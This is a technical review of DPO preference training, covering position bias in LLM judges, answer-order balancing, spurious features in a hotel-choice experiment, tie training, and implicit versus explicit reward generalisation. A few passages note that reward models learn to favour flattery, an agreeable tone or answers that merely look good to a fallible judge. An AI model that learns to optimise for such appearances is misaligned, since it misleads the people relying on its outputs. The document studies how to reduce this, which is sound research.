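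Evaluators and reward models that read both answers at once can also be sensitive to their order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several such models with the answers in original, reversed and random order. On one benchmark, RRM-7B's accuracy varied by 46.2 percentage points depending on the order. The paper's own model, which had seen answers in random order during its reinforcement-learning stage, remained stable.

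The third place is the input of an LLM judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's verdict on two summaries depended on their order. In 794 of its 908 such cases, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one case it picked whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini picked the second both times in 273 of 329 cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned the same way, but less strongly, in its 142 cases. By contrast, *UPA* (2026) describes language models as often favouring the first option, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found some models that favoured the first, some that favoured the second and some that were fairly balanced. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

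A biased judge can also affect ordinary DPO if it labels the training pairs. Suppose the judge tends to pick the second answer, and the second answer always comes from the same model. Many of the chosen answers will then come from that model whether or not they are better, and DPO will train on that model's style. Showing the answers in random order turns this systematic error into noise. The noise is likely to be worst for near-identical answers, since position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

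### Balancing the training pairs

*DIAL* (2026) divides the remedies for judges into those that correct verdicts during evaluation and those that change the judge through training. For training on "A" and "B" answers, the simplest remedy is to put the better option first or second at random. This works well for large datasets but less well for small ones. With 200 pairs, the share in which "A" is correct has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, so roughly three in ten random orderings will miss an even split by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

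"A" is the correct answer in 53.5% of the pairs, which is a weak cue. Learning this cue alone would lower the DPO loss only from 0.693 to 0.691, but at β = 0.1 it would roughly quadruple the odds of the model answering "A". Making "A" correct in exactly 100 of the 200 pairs avoids this problem without any drawback.

The balance should also hold within each category. Suppose the 200 pairs cover five kinds of harm, with 40 pairs each. If the order is random, the share of pairs with the preferred answer first has a standard deviation of 7.9 points in each category, so individual categories can be uneven even when the total is balanced. A model could then learn to answer "A" about hacking and "B" about weapons. That rule would raise accuracy on familiar categories but would not help on a new one, so it would look as if the preference had failed to transfer.

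Multiple-choice data is "choice-balanced" when the answer that shows the behaviour of interest is equally likely to be "A" or "B". Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used five such datasets in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. One question offers a dollar for each correct quiz answer now or two dollars next week, and the behaviour is to prefer the smaller, earlier reward. The researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity, not by training it on preferences. The vector was the average difference between the activity for answers with and without the behaviour, measured at the answer letter. If "A" always showed the behaviour, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters "A" and "B". In balanced data, the letter differences cancel. They also cancel in the first DPO updates on letter answers, because those updates too depend on a difference between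 the chosen and the rejected answer.

A stricter method includes every pair twice, once in each order, and relabels the copy. If "A" was correct in the original, "B" is correct in the copy, because the better text has moved. Without relabelling, "A" would be correct for both orders of the same two texts, and only the position could explain the labels.

Copies can also leak information between the training and test sets. This happened in Kirin's first version, with a separate linear classifier. The data contained each pair in both directions, and a random split by row put one direction in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier's measured accuracy was 84.5%. In the corrected experiment, which kept both directions of a pair in the same set, it was 61.5%.

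### Why an existing lean survives balanced data

All of these methods remove the link between position and quality from the labels. They do not remove a lean that the model already has. In DPO this follows directly from the loss, which measures change from the reference model. For a prompt with two options, rearranging the definition of the margin gives

log-odds of "A" after training = log-odds of "A" before training + margin / β

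where the margin is the one in favour of "A". A model that gives "B" nine times the probability of "A" before reading the options closely starts at log-odds of −2.2. Its loss at that point is nevertheless the same as an unbiased model's. If the data is balanced, adding a constant in favour of either letter can't lower the loss on average, so training has no direct reason to remove the −2.2.

Training can make the lean matter less, so that it decides only the close cases. Suppose that "A" is correct and the model has learned a margin of 0.5 from the content. At β = 0.1, this adds 5 to the log-odds, raising them to 2.8, and the model answers "A". If the two options are close and the margin is only 0.1, the log-odds reach only −1.2 and the model still answers "B".

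### A DPO pipeline for placing advertisements

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that shows both the method of swapped copies and its limits. The researchers asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, they produced four versions of the answer, with the ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared two versions at a time in random order. For each of six questions, such as which version read more smoothly, they chose A, B or a tie. The researchers collected judgements once with the ads labelled as sponsored and once without the label.

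The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to predict these judgements. They split the source questions into 80% for training and 20% for testing before creating preference pairs. If an annotator had picked version A, "A" was the chosen answer in two pairs, with "B" rejected in one and the tie rejected in the other. If the annotator had declared a tie, the tie was chosen over "A" in one pair and over "B" in another. The researchers also added copies of the pairs with the two versions swapped and the letters reversed. This produced so many pairs comparing a letter with a tie that they kept only a random subset of those, leaving 23,530 training pairs for labelled ads.

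One pass of DPO at β = 0.1 raised accuracy on labelled ads from 40.25% to 47.93%, and five passes raised it to 50.54%, the paper's headline figure. The best of eight much larger models without this training reached 48.14%, so the small model overtook it only in the second pass. On unlabelled ads, five passes raised accuracy from 36.52% to 55.76%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%.

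The results for each correct answer show what happened to the model's lean towards "B":

| Correct answer | Labelled ads, before → after DPO | Unlabelled ads, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20.22% → 49.36% | 12.21% → 49.55% |
| B | 77.89% → 67.07% | 66.69% → 63.31% |
| Tie | 5.82% → 20.50% | 22.33% → 52.52% |

Before training, the model correctly identified a far larger share of the cases where "B" was correct than of those where "A" was. After training, the gap shrank from 58 points to 18 for labelled ads and from 54 to 14 for unlabelled ones. This fits the formula above, with the lean still deciding some of the closer comparisons, although other explanations are possible. The test for labelled ads has 3,714 rows, almost exactly twice the number of judgements in a fifth of the data, so it probably contains each comparison in both orders. If so, differences in content cannot explain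 the remaining gap.

A direct swap test of the trained model would have settled the matter, but Ai and colleagues report one only for the eight larger models. After a swap, those models failed to give the matching verdict in 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable one failed in 24.4%. Failures were most common on the question of which ad the reader would be more likely to click. They were least common on how visible the ad was, which is perhaps the easiest of the six questions to answer from the text.

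The test conversations were new, but they came from the same source as the training conversations and used the same four ad positions and six questions. The gains therefore show transfer to new items within a familiar category. Training on five of the six questions and testing on the sixth would have been a simple way to examine transfer to an unseen category.

### Correcting for order at test time

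Balanced training can leave some position bias in place, so the test needs its own correction. Randomising the order takes the least computation. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, which studies judges that follow a scoring rubric, random shuffling is enough if the only aim is to improve correlation with human ratings. It is less adequate for individual decisions. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias in that study, changing the order reversed the top-ranked choice in 21% to 38% of cases. A judge can favour the first position on some items and the last on others, so its verdicts can be unstable even when its average bias is near zero.

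Scoring both orders deals with each item separately. *UPA* asks a judge for a number from 1 to 5, where 5 strongly favours the first answer and 1 strongly favours the second. The corrected score for answer a over answer b is

½ × [ s(a,b) + 6 − s(b,a) ]

A judge that gives 5 in both orders has shown only that it prefers whichever answer comes first, and the formula returns 3, a tie. If it gives 5 when a comes first and 3 when b comes first, the formula returns 4, a slight preference for a.

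A strong position bias can hide a real preference when a model's probabilities are averaged over both answer orders, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model picks option X with a probability of 99% when X comes first and 3% when it comes second. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 64%, because a constant position bias cancels exactly on that scale. Position bias cannot create a preference in the averaged probabilities, since a model that responds only to position will average 50%.

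Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, instead repeated each comparison with the options in both orders. They trained a model with DPO to predict which of two wrong options in a computer-science quiz more students would choose. The prompt contains both options, and the model outputs a line of reasoning followed by "A" or "B". They ran the model with some randomness until the verdicts from the two orders agreed, and picked an option at random if the verdicts still differed after ten attempts.

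This method is similar to averaging log-odds. Suppose the model picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 30% when it comes second. Both verdicts favour X in 27% of attempts and the other option in 7%, so X wins 79% of the attempts in which the verdicts agree. Doubling the average log-odds gives the same figure. The method takes up to 20 runs per comparison. Discarding every pair with inconsistent verdicts would take fewer runs but would distort the test. In Kirin's data, about a quarter of the pairs would remain, and the evaluator would seem to be right on nearly 80% of them.

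None of these corrections separates a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position, because the answer labelled "A" normally comes first. The 2025 paper *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* separates the two by swapping the labels and the order independently, which gives four versions of each prompt, and then combines the probabilities from all four. The distinction matters for a preference experiment if the test uses different labels from the training data.

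### Held-out categories tested in both orders

*Story Imprinting* (2026) applied this kind of test to categories that were absent from training. The experiment used SFT on short stories, not preference pairs, so it does not show what DPO would do. In each story, one character helps another with either a spreadsheet or a personal crisis. The helper always gives good advice and never states a preference, but the narration suggests one through body language, such as fingers that pause when someone mentions a formula. One set of 4,000 stories implied that helpers liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support, a second set implied the reverse, and a third was neutral.

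After training Kimi-K2.6 on each set, with four random seeds, the researchers asked it which of two tasks it would prefer and told it to answer with a single letter. They combined 20 tasks from one category with 20 from another and showed all 400 pairs in both orders. They then averaged the probability of the letter that stood for the analytical task. The tests covered the trained categories and three held-out comparisons:

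| Analytical task vs. emotional or social task | After "likes spreadsheets" stories | After "dislikes spreadsheets" stories | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets vs. emotional support (trained) | 66% | 16% | 50 |
| Logic puzzles vs. comforting books and films | 61% | 32% | 29 |
| Tabletop strategy vs. heartfelt writing | 41% | 24% | 17 |
| Investing vs. celebrations and gifts | 50% | 37% | 13 |

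A bias towards one letter would have pulled all of these figures towards 50%, so it cannot explain the differences. The held-out differences were 0.58, 0.34 and 0.26 times the trained one. The preference extended to categories that the stories never mentioned, but it was weaker there, and the researchers had chosen those categories because they were related to the trained ones.

Comparison with the neutral stories reveals a further asymmetry, since a liking for spreadsheets carried over to logic puzzles but an aversion evidently did not. The neutral stories left the model at 43% for spreadsheets and 36% for logic puzzles. Relative to these figures, the "likes spreadsheets" stories raised the two preferences by 23 and 25 points, so the whole effect carried over. The "dislikes spreadsheets" stories lowered them by 27 and 4 points, so only 0.15 of the effect carried over.

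## A hotel-choice model that relied on irrelevant details

Models can learn many spurious features from preference pairs besides answer order. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied when DPO makes a model rely on such features, and whether correct labels or more data can prevent it. They used a mathematical argument and an experiment on hotels. After ordinary DPO, a small model picked the better of two hotels 92% of the time when irrelevant details such as lobby size favoured the right answer, but only 64% of the time when they favoured the wrong one.

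Each prompt described a traveller's needs and two invented hotels, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose the better hotel. A formula calculated each hotel's true value from its price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities. Seven other details had no effect on true value: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, these details correlated almost perfectly with true value, so better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. The chosen answer was always the hotel with the higher true value, so every label was correct.

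The researchers trained the model for one pass through 5,000 pairs at β = 0.1, and repeated the run with five random seeds. They then tested it on three sets of 2,000 new pairs. One set kept the link between true value and the irrelevant details, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that better hotels had older buildings and smaller lobbies. They also tried tie training, a remedy that adds pairs of hotels with nearly equal true value. The irrelevant details differ as much as possible in high-contrast ties and only a little in low-contrast ties.

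| Training | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| DPO with high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Even after ordinary DPO, the model responded somewhat to true value. A model that chose by the irrelevant details alone would have scored close to 0% on the reversed test. The paper gives no scores for the model before training, so it is unclear how much of this sensitivity came from DPO.

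High-contrast ties left the model better at the reversed test than at the test with no link. This is probably because the irrelevant details in the reversed test favour the worse hotel roughly in proportion to the gap in true value. If the model gives those details only a little weight, they weaken its preference for the better hotel without reversing it. In the test with no link, the details are random and can easily outweigh a small difference in true value.

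Option order was not a serious confound. The program drew two hotels at random as options A and B and labelled the better one as correct. Judging by the accuracy figures, each letter was correct in about half of the test pairs. But the model leaned towards B. On the reversed test, ordinary DPO gave 55.72% accuracy when A was correct and 72.76% when B was. High-contrast ties reduced the gap, with 80.60% for A and 92.86% for B. For ordinary DPO with the link removed, the paper reports 74.48% for A, 77.81% for B and 74.00% overall. At least one of these three figures must be wrong, because overall accuracy cannot be lower than the accuracy for both letters.

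### Why correct labels can still reward an irrelevant feature

The mathematical argument replaces the language model with a log-linear one, which multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Training can change the weights but not the features. Suppose that there are only two features, star rating, which matters, and lobby size, which does not. Write Δc for the chosen hotel's lead in stars and Δs for its lead in lobby size. The DPO margin is then

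margin = β × (a × Δc + b × Δs)

where a and b are the changes in the two weights since the start of training. If the model learned only what matters, b would be 0.

Moya and colleagues also assume that margins stay well below 1 in size. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

loss ≈ ln 2 − margin/2 + margin²/8

This expression is lowest at a margin of 2, and its second and third terms equal (margin − 2)²/8 plus a constant. The best weights therefore bring the margins of all the training pairs as close as possible to 2.

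Now suppose that in half of the pairs, the better hotel has one more star and a lobby one size larger. In the other half, it has three more stars and a lobby of the same size. With β = 2, the margins are 2(a + b) in the first half and 6a in the second. Star rating alone cannot bring both margins to 2, because a would have to be both 1 and 1/3. Setting a = 1/3 and b = 2/3 brings both to 2. The model then gives one extra lobby size twice as much weight as one extra star, although the better hotel won every comparison because of its stars.

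A margin of 2 is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact loss also rewards lobby size, because every one-star pair increases b and no pair in the data decreases it.

Theorem 4.1 extends this result to any number of features. It gives two conditions, either of which will generally produce a non-zero weight on irrelevant features. One is that chosen answers have more of an irrelevant feature on average, as in the example. The other is that differences in an irrelevant feature go together with differences in a relevant one, which can matter even if the average difference is zero. Suppose the better hotel has the larger lobby in the one-star pairs and the smaller lobby in the three-star pairs. The average difference in lobby size is zero, but the best weights are a = 1/2 and b = 1/2.

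The theorem holds "generically", meaning that it allows exceptions that are rare in a mathematical sense. One important exception occurs when human raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to star ratings, for example preferring a hotel with a one-star lead 73% of the time and one with a three-star lead 95% of the time. A weight on stars alone predicts both rates exactly, so with unlimited data DPO would learn to ignore the lobby. When every label is correct, however, a three-star lead wins no more often than a one-star lead. A log-linear model with a weight on stars alone cannot represent that, and the weight on lobby size makes up part of the difference.

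The exception does not apply to the hotel experiment, where the labels were always correct, and real raters are unlikely to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Still, it makes the general conclusion less broad than it first appears. The paper's simulations of linear models closely matched its formulas, but the raters' choices in the main simulation also depended on the irrelevant features, so the match is weak evidence about what happens when labels are correct.

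The argument also applies to reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which use the same training loss with β = 1 and no reference model.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

In the hotel example, doubling the number of pairs would change neither their averages nor the best weights. Theorem 5.3 turns this observation into a bound on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible model in a new setting:

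shortfall ≤ shift term + estimation term

The estimation term comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The shift term is the shortfall that would remain even if the model had learned perfectly from unlimited training data, so more pairs from the same source cannot reduce it.

This only causes harm if the link changes after training. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the model still gets every pair of the original kind right. But if the better hotel in a new pair has one more star and a lobby one size smaller, the difference in scores is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the model picks the worse hotel.

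An experiment with a small neural network supports the prediction. The network's inputs mixed relevant and irrelevant features nonlinearly, so it could not read either kind directly from them. Its accuracy on pairs with the link reversed stayed at about 25% as the researchers increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They did not run the same test on the language model, so there is only indirect evidence that more data would not have helped with the hotels.

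### How ties reduce the weight on irrelevant features

Tie training keeps the same loss function but adds pairs in which both answers have the same true value and differ only in irrelevant features. The developer either picks the "chosen" answer at random or includes each pair twice with opposite labels.

Training on random labels penalises any preference between the two answers. Consider two hotels with the same star rating, one of which has a lobby one size larger. With β = 2 and b = 2/3, the model prefers the larger lobby by a margin of 1.33. A label that favours the larger lobby pushes b up with a strength of σ(−1.33) = 0.21, while a label that favours the smaller one pushes b down with a strength of σ(1.33) = 0.79. The two labels are equally common, so on average b falls until the model has no preference. The weight on stars isn't directly affected, because the hotels have the same rating.

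If such ties make up 30% of the training data in the example, the best weight on lobby size falls by about half, from b = 0.67 to b = 0.34. The best weight on stars rises slightly, from a = 0.33 to a = 0.37, because the model relies less on lobby size to predict which hotel is preferred. For the new pair with one more star and a smaller lobby, the score is now just above zero, so the model picks the better hotel. With still more ties, b would approach 0 and a would approach 0.4, which is the weight that training on star ratings alone would give. But the developer can't train on ties alone, because they don't show whether more stars are good or bad.

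In the hotel experiment, about half of the improvement came from a small share of ties. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the training data, and to 86.4% when they made up half. The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so these models also trained on more data. But the amount of data cannot explain why models trained on high-contrast ties scored almost 10 points higher on the reversed test than models trained on low-contrast ties, because the table compares equal numbers of each.

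The proof that ties help (Theorem 6.2) assumes a log-linear model and small margins. It also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the overall pull towards irrelevant features through their links with relevant ones. This condition holds in the lobby example, but developers with several irrelevant features would have to check it in their own data. Even when it holds, the theorem only limits a combined measure of the irrelevant weights, so the weight on a single feature could still rise.

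A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), confirmed in simulations that some ties can increase a linear model's reliance on irrelevant features, and the theory correctly predicted which ones. The paper recommends training on the ordinary pairs first, then selecting the ties on which the trained model has the strongest preference. A tie between answers that the model already rates equally has no effect.

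This selection made a large difference in a new version of the hotel task. The researchers created ties by copying the better hotel and replacing its seven irrelevant details with another hotel's. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for randomly sampled ones. The remedy worked less well on a task with more realistic text, based on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safer and less safe answers. For most training pairs in this task, the researchers inserted more emojis into the safe answer. When they reversed this pattern, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

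### Finding ties when true value is hard to judge

The researchers in the hotel experiment had a formula for true value, so they could calculate which hotels were equally good. Finding ties is probably the hardest part of tie training, and no such formula exists for honesty or good medical advice.

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the work, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) suggest letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good. They believe some companies already collect such judgements but leave the tied pairs out of training. They also suggest asking a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. The two answers need not be exactly equal in quality. In the linear simulations, near-ties still reduced the weights on irrelevant features as long as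 differences in relevant features were small compared with differences in irrelevant ones.

A biased annotator is a more serious problem than an imprecise one. Suppose an annotator unconsciously treats a larger lobby as worth half a star. They will declare a tie between a hotel with the larger lobby and one with half a star more. Training on that pair with random labels teaches the model to be indifferent between the two hotels, which it can do by valuing a larger lobby at half a star, as the annotator does.

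One commenter on the post raised a version of this problem, objecting that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset seemed like cheating. The commenter also asked how it would help with answers that merely look good to a fallible judge. The authors replied that a model can learn to value looking good even if every label reflects real quality, and that training on answers tied in real quality would reduce this tendency. They conceded that tie training does not help anyone find such ties, and that it addresses a model's tendency to learn the wrong goal from correct labels, not mistakes in the labels.

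The commenter described a more typical case, in which quick judgements supply the labels and slow, careful judgements are available for a few pairs. Answers that tie under careful judgement could still differ in how good they look at a glance. The authors agreed that training on these ties would make the model rely less on superficial appeal, but only as far as the careful judgements were accurate. The commenter thought the idea might make sense but wanted a real test before drawing conclusions. That seems fair, since the evidence from language models so far comes from a model with 1 billion parameters and from irrelevant features that the researchers planted.

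The same problem occurs beyond invented hotels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that reward models rely on because they correlate with human preferences. It is not yet known whether ties would reduce this reliance in a large model.

Thornley and colleagues compare ties with a more direct remedy, which uses pairs where the better answer deliberately has less of an irrelevant feature. For example, the chosen hotel could have more stars and a smaller lobby. Such pairs reduce the weight on that feature faster than ties do, but the developer has to identify the feature first. Too many such pairs could also make the model averse to large lobbies. Ties stop having an effect once the weight reaches zero, and they can work on features nobody has identified, provided the tied answers happen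 to differ in them.

### Why narrow data makes the problem worse

The hotel tests changed how features went together but covered only hotels, so they do not show whether a preference carries over to an unseen category. The theory is still relevant to that question, because restricting the data to one category creates its own links between features.

In the earlier hacking example, the features "refuses a harmful request" and "refuses a request about computers" always occur together. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this case because it requires that no feature be perfectly predictable from the others. The pairs determine only the sum of the two weights, and because both weights receive identical updates, each ends up with half. At β = 2, both weights are 1/2 and the margin on the hacking prompts is 2. Only the first feature applies to a request for help with violence, and only the second applies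 to an innocent question about installing a printer, so the margin in favour of refusing is 1 in both cases.

Replacing half of the hacking pairs with pairs about violence makes the margin 2(a + b) for hacking and 2a for violence. Both equal 2 when a = 1 and b = 0. At those values, the model refuses harmful requests on both topics with the full margin, and the printer question no longer pushes it towards refusal. The second category helps because it contains harmful requests that have nothing to do with computers. It would not help with a feature that both categories share, such as a habit of starting every refusal with an apology.

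In general, the fewer categories the pairs cover, the more features correlate with the label, and the less the learned preference may depend on the feature that matters in other categories. Ties can reduce reliance on some of these features, such as length or tone, by pairing two equally good refusals that differ in them. A tie that separates harm from computers is much harder to find, since it would need a request about computers for which refusing and helping are equally good.

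## Judging unseen answer pairs with a DPO-trained model

A DPO-trained model can both write and judge answers, so researchers can test transfer by measuring how accurately it ranks answers in a new category. This requires only labelled pairs and four probability calculations per pair, one for each answer under the trained model and under the reference model. In the hacking example, 200 labelled pairs about violence would be enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

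Every implicit reward is 0 before training, so accuracy starts at 50% on any set of pairs if ties count as half. After training, a pair counts as correct if the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have risen at all, even if the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

### Implicit and explicit rewards on new datasets

The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a single score. Developers train it on the same pairs with almost the same loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., Findings of EMNLP 2024) compared the two kinds of reward using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which are now old models. The researchers trained each model on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena (a collection of human votes between chatbots' answers),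 then tested it on the other two datasets and on three more, which covered general chat, long answers to questions, and summaries.

On new pairs from the training dataset, neither kind of reward had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in 95% of the experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

Both rewards lost much more than that by moving to new data. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, each scored about 77% on the training dataset, but on the others the explicit reward scored 66% and the implicit one 63%. Some of this drop may come from test sets with noisier labels. Comparing different training sets on the same test set avoids that problem, as in these results for Gemma-2B (implicit reward first, explicit second):

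| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% / 77.7% | 56.8% / 58.0% | 71.1% / 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% / 63.9% | 70.8% / 70.4% | 62.6% / 67.4% |
| Arena | 67.0% / 66.2% | 52.4% / 54.2% | 72.9% / 74.1% |

Training on UltraFeedback was almost as good for ranking Arena pairs as training on Arena itself. But after training on Arena, the implicit reward ranked HH-RLHF pairs barely better than chance. The datasets differ in size as well as content, so the table does not show why transfer varied, but it depended far more on the two datasets involved than on the type of reward.

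The safety pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, are closer to an unseen category. The implicit reward ranked 68% of them correctly after training on HH-RLHF, whose labels cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, 51% after UltraFeedback and only 33% after Arena. Training on Arena therefore moved the model towards the worse answer in most safety pairs, perhaps because people who vote on chatbots dislike refusals. The explicit reward scored slightly higher in all three cases but followed the same pattern.

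Lin and colleagues also tested separately two changes that usually occur together. In one test only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and in the other only the answers did, because a different model wrote them. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both. They then used each reward to label a DPO-trained Gemma-2B's own answers and trained the model on those labels for two rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

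### Same meaning, different words

Later evidence makes the comparison less one-sided. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguished changes of wording from changes of subject:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
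| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on general chat, the implicit reward was about 10 points better than the explicit one on maths and code. This conflicts with one of Lin and colleagues' results. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which also cover maths and code, their Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83% with the explicit reward and 72% with the implicit one. The two studies used different models and training settings, so it remains unclear which reward is better when the subject differs from the training data.

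The last row is the most relevant to narrow data. Both rewards ranked new maths pairs from the training source almost perfectly but were close to chance on general chat and code, so a tie between them is not evidence that either transferred.

The fifth row suggests that the implicit reward had learned the wording of the training answers rather than what made them correct. A simpler experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. They trained four small models to agree with statements, using four hand-written expressions of agreement as chosen answers and four of disagreement as rejected ones. With these answers, both rewards were right every time, even on new prompts. On paraphrased answers, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right in only 2% of pairs and usually scored the disagreeing answer higher.

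A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose each answer is a single token, training changes only the unembeddings, and "Yes" is the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one. The odds between "Yes" and "No" depend only on their own unembeddings, so DPO changes those two and not the ones for "Sure" and "Nope". The odds between "Sure" and "Nope" therefore do not change, and their implicit rewards remain tied however long training lasts. An explicit reward model does not have this problem because it scores the model's internal state after reading the answer. If "Sure" produces a state similar to the one "Yes" produces, training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

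With longer answers, the effect can reverse the ranking. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that could have replaced it, often its synonyms. An update can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. This account explains the failures on new wording, but not why the implicit reward sometimes did better on new subjects, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

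A rival explanation is that judging answers is often easier than writing them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, argues that an explicit reward model only has to learn a fairly simple judgement, while DPO has to learn the more complex skill of producing good answers. In its experiments on Reddit summaries, a DPO-trained model beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time. An extra round of DPO on the model's own summaries, ranked by an explicit reward model, raised this to 59.3% without any new human labels. When the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them hardly more complex than judging them, the extra round added only 1.3 points.

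The paper also compared the two rewards by sampling up to 25 summaries per post and keeping the one each reward scored highest. Selecting with the explicit reward gave better summaries than selecting with DPO's implicit reward, and using the implicit reward without the reference model gave results in between. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the reference model did not explain the difference in accuracy.

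Another experiment tested whether a model must learn to write correct answers to judge them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After training, Pythia-1B generated no correct routes, but its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%.

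This result counts against the difficulty of writing as an explanation for ranking accuracy, and dependence on wording is better supported. The difficulty of writing could still explain why models trained with DPO write worse answers than models trained using an explicit reward, as Razin and colleagues accept.

### Im and Li's guarantee

Under some conditions, the implicit reward provably generalises to new prompts. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) studies prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it. For a value such as risk aversion, "Yes" is the chosen answer to cautious statements and "No" to bold ones. The test uses the same two answers as training, so the problem of new wording in the answers does not arise.

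The theory assumes one-token answers and represents each prompt by the model's last internal state, g(x). There are K values, and the prompts for each form two clusters, one for statements that express the value and one for statements that reject it. The two clusters lie on opposite sides of a shared centre, along a direction perpendicular to those of all the other values. Each cluster has Q training examples, so the dataset has 2KQ examples.

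Im and Li call a new example correct if its DPO margin is positive. If training changes only the unembeddings, the margin on a new prompt x′ changes at a rate proportional to

β² × average over training examples of [ σ(−rᵢ) × Sᵢ × g(x′)·g(xᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the current margin on training example i, and Sᵢ is 2 if that example has the same chosen and rejected answers as the new one, −2 if they are reversed, and 0 if the two examples have no answers in common. A training example whose internal state is similar to the new prompt's therefore helps if the two have the same label and does harm if they have opposite labels.

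Classical theory often describes a model that has trained until its loss is almost zero. Im and Li instead follow DPO for a limited time, until every training margin lies between about 0.03 and 1.1, because developers usually stop fine-tuning early. The time needed to reach that point grows in proportion to K. Their Theorem 5.2 then states that, with high probability,

error on new examples ≤ 2 × K × Q² × e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

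provided that the clusters are tight and the values have few answers in common. For a fixed Q, the bound grows in proportion to the number of values. Keeping it constant takes slightly more examples per value as values are added, so the total grows somewhat faster than K. Going from one value to 16, for instance, requires about 21 times as much data to keep the bound at 100%.

The absolute numbers are of no practical use. With a single value, the bound stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until each cluster has about 5.6 billion examples, compared with 500 in the dataset Im and Li used. They give a tighter version in an appendix, but the simple formula is best read as describing trends. Their experiment supports the trend. When they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 values, margins on both training and new statements grew more slowly with more values.

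The theorem bounds the error on new draws from the training distribution, so it does not cover a category absent from training. For example, if a model is trained on risk aversion, the bound applies to new statements about risk but not to statements about honesty.

The theory's assumptions suggest little transfer between such values. If honesty has a direction at right angles to every trained value, its statements resemble the training statements only through the shared centre. That part is the same for "Yes" and "No" examples, so in balanced data their effects roughly cancel and the expected margin on honesty is about zero. Transfer to a new category therefore requires some overlap with the trained ones. Im and Li found almost no overlap among ten values in Llama-2-7B after removing the shared part. Different kinds of unsafe request seem to overlap much more, judging by the refusal directions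 described earlier, so safety training may transfer better.

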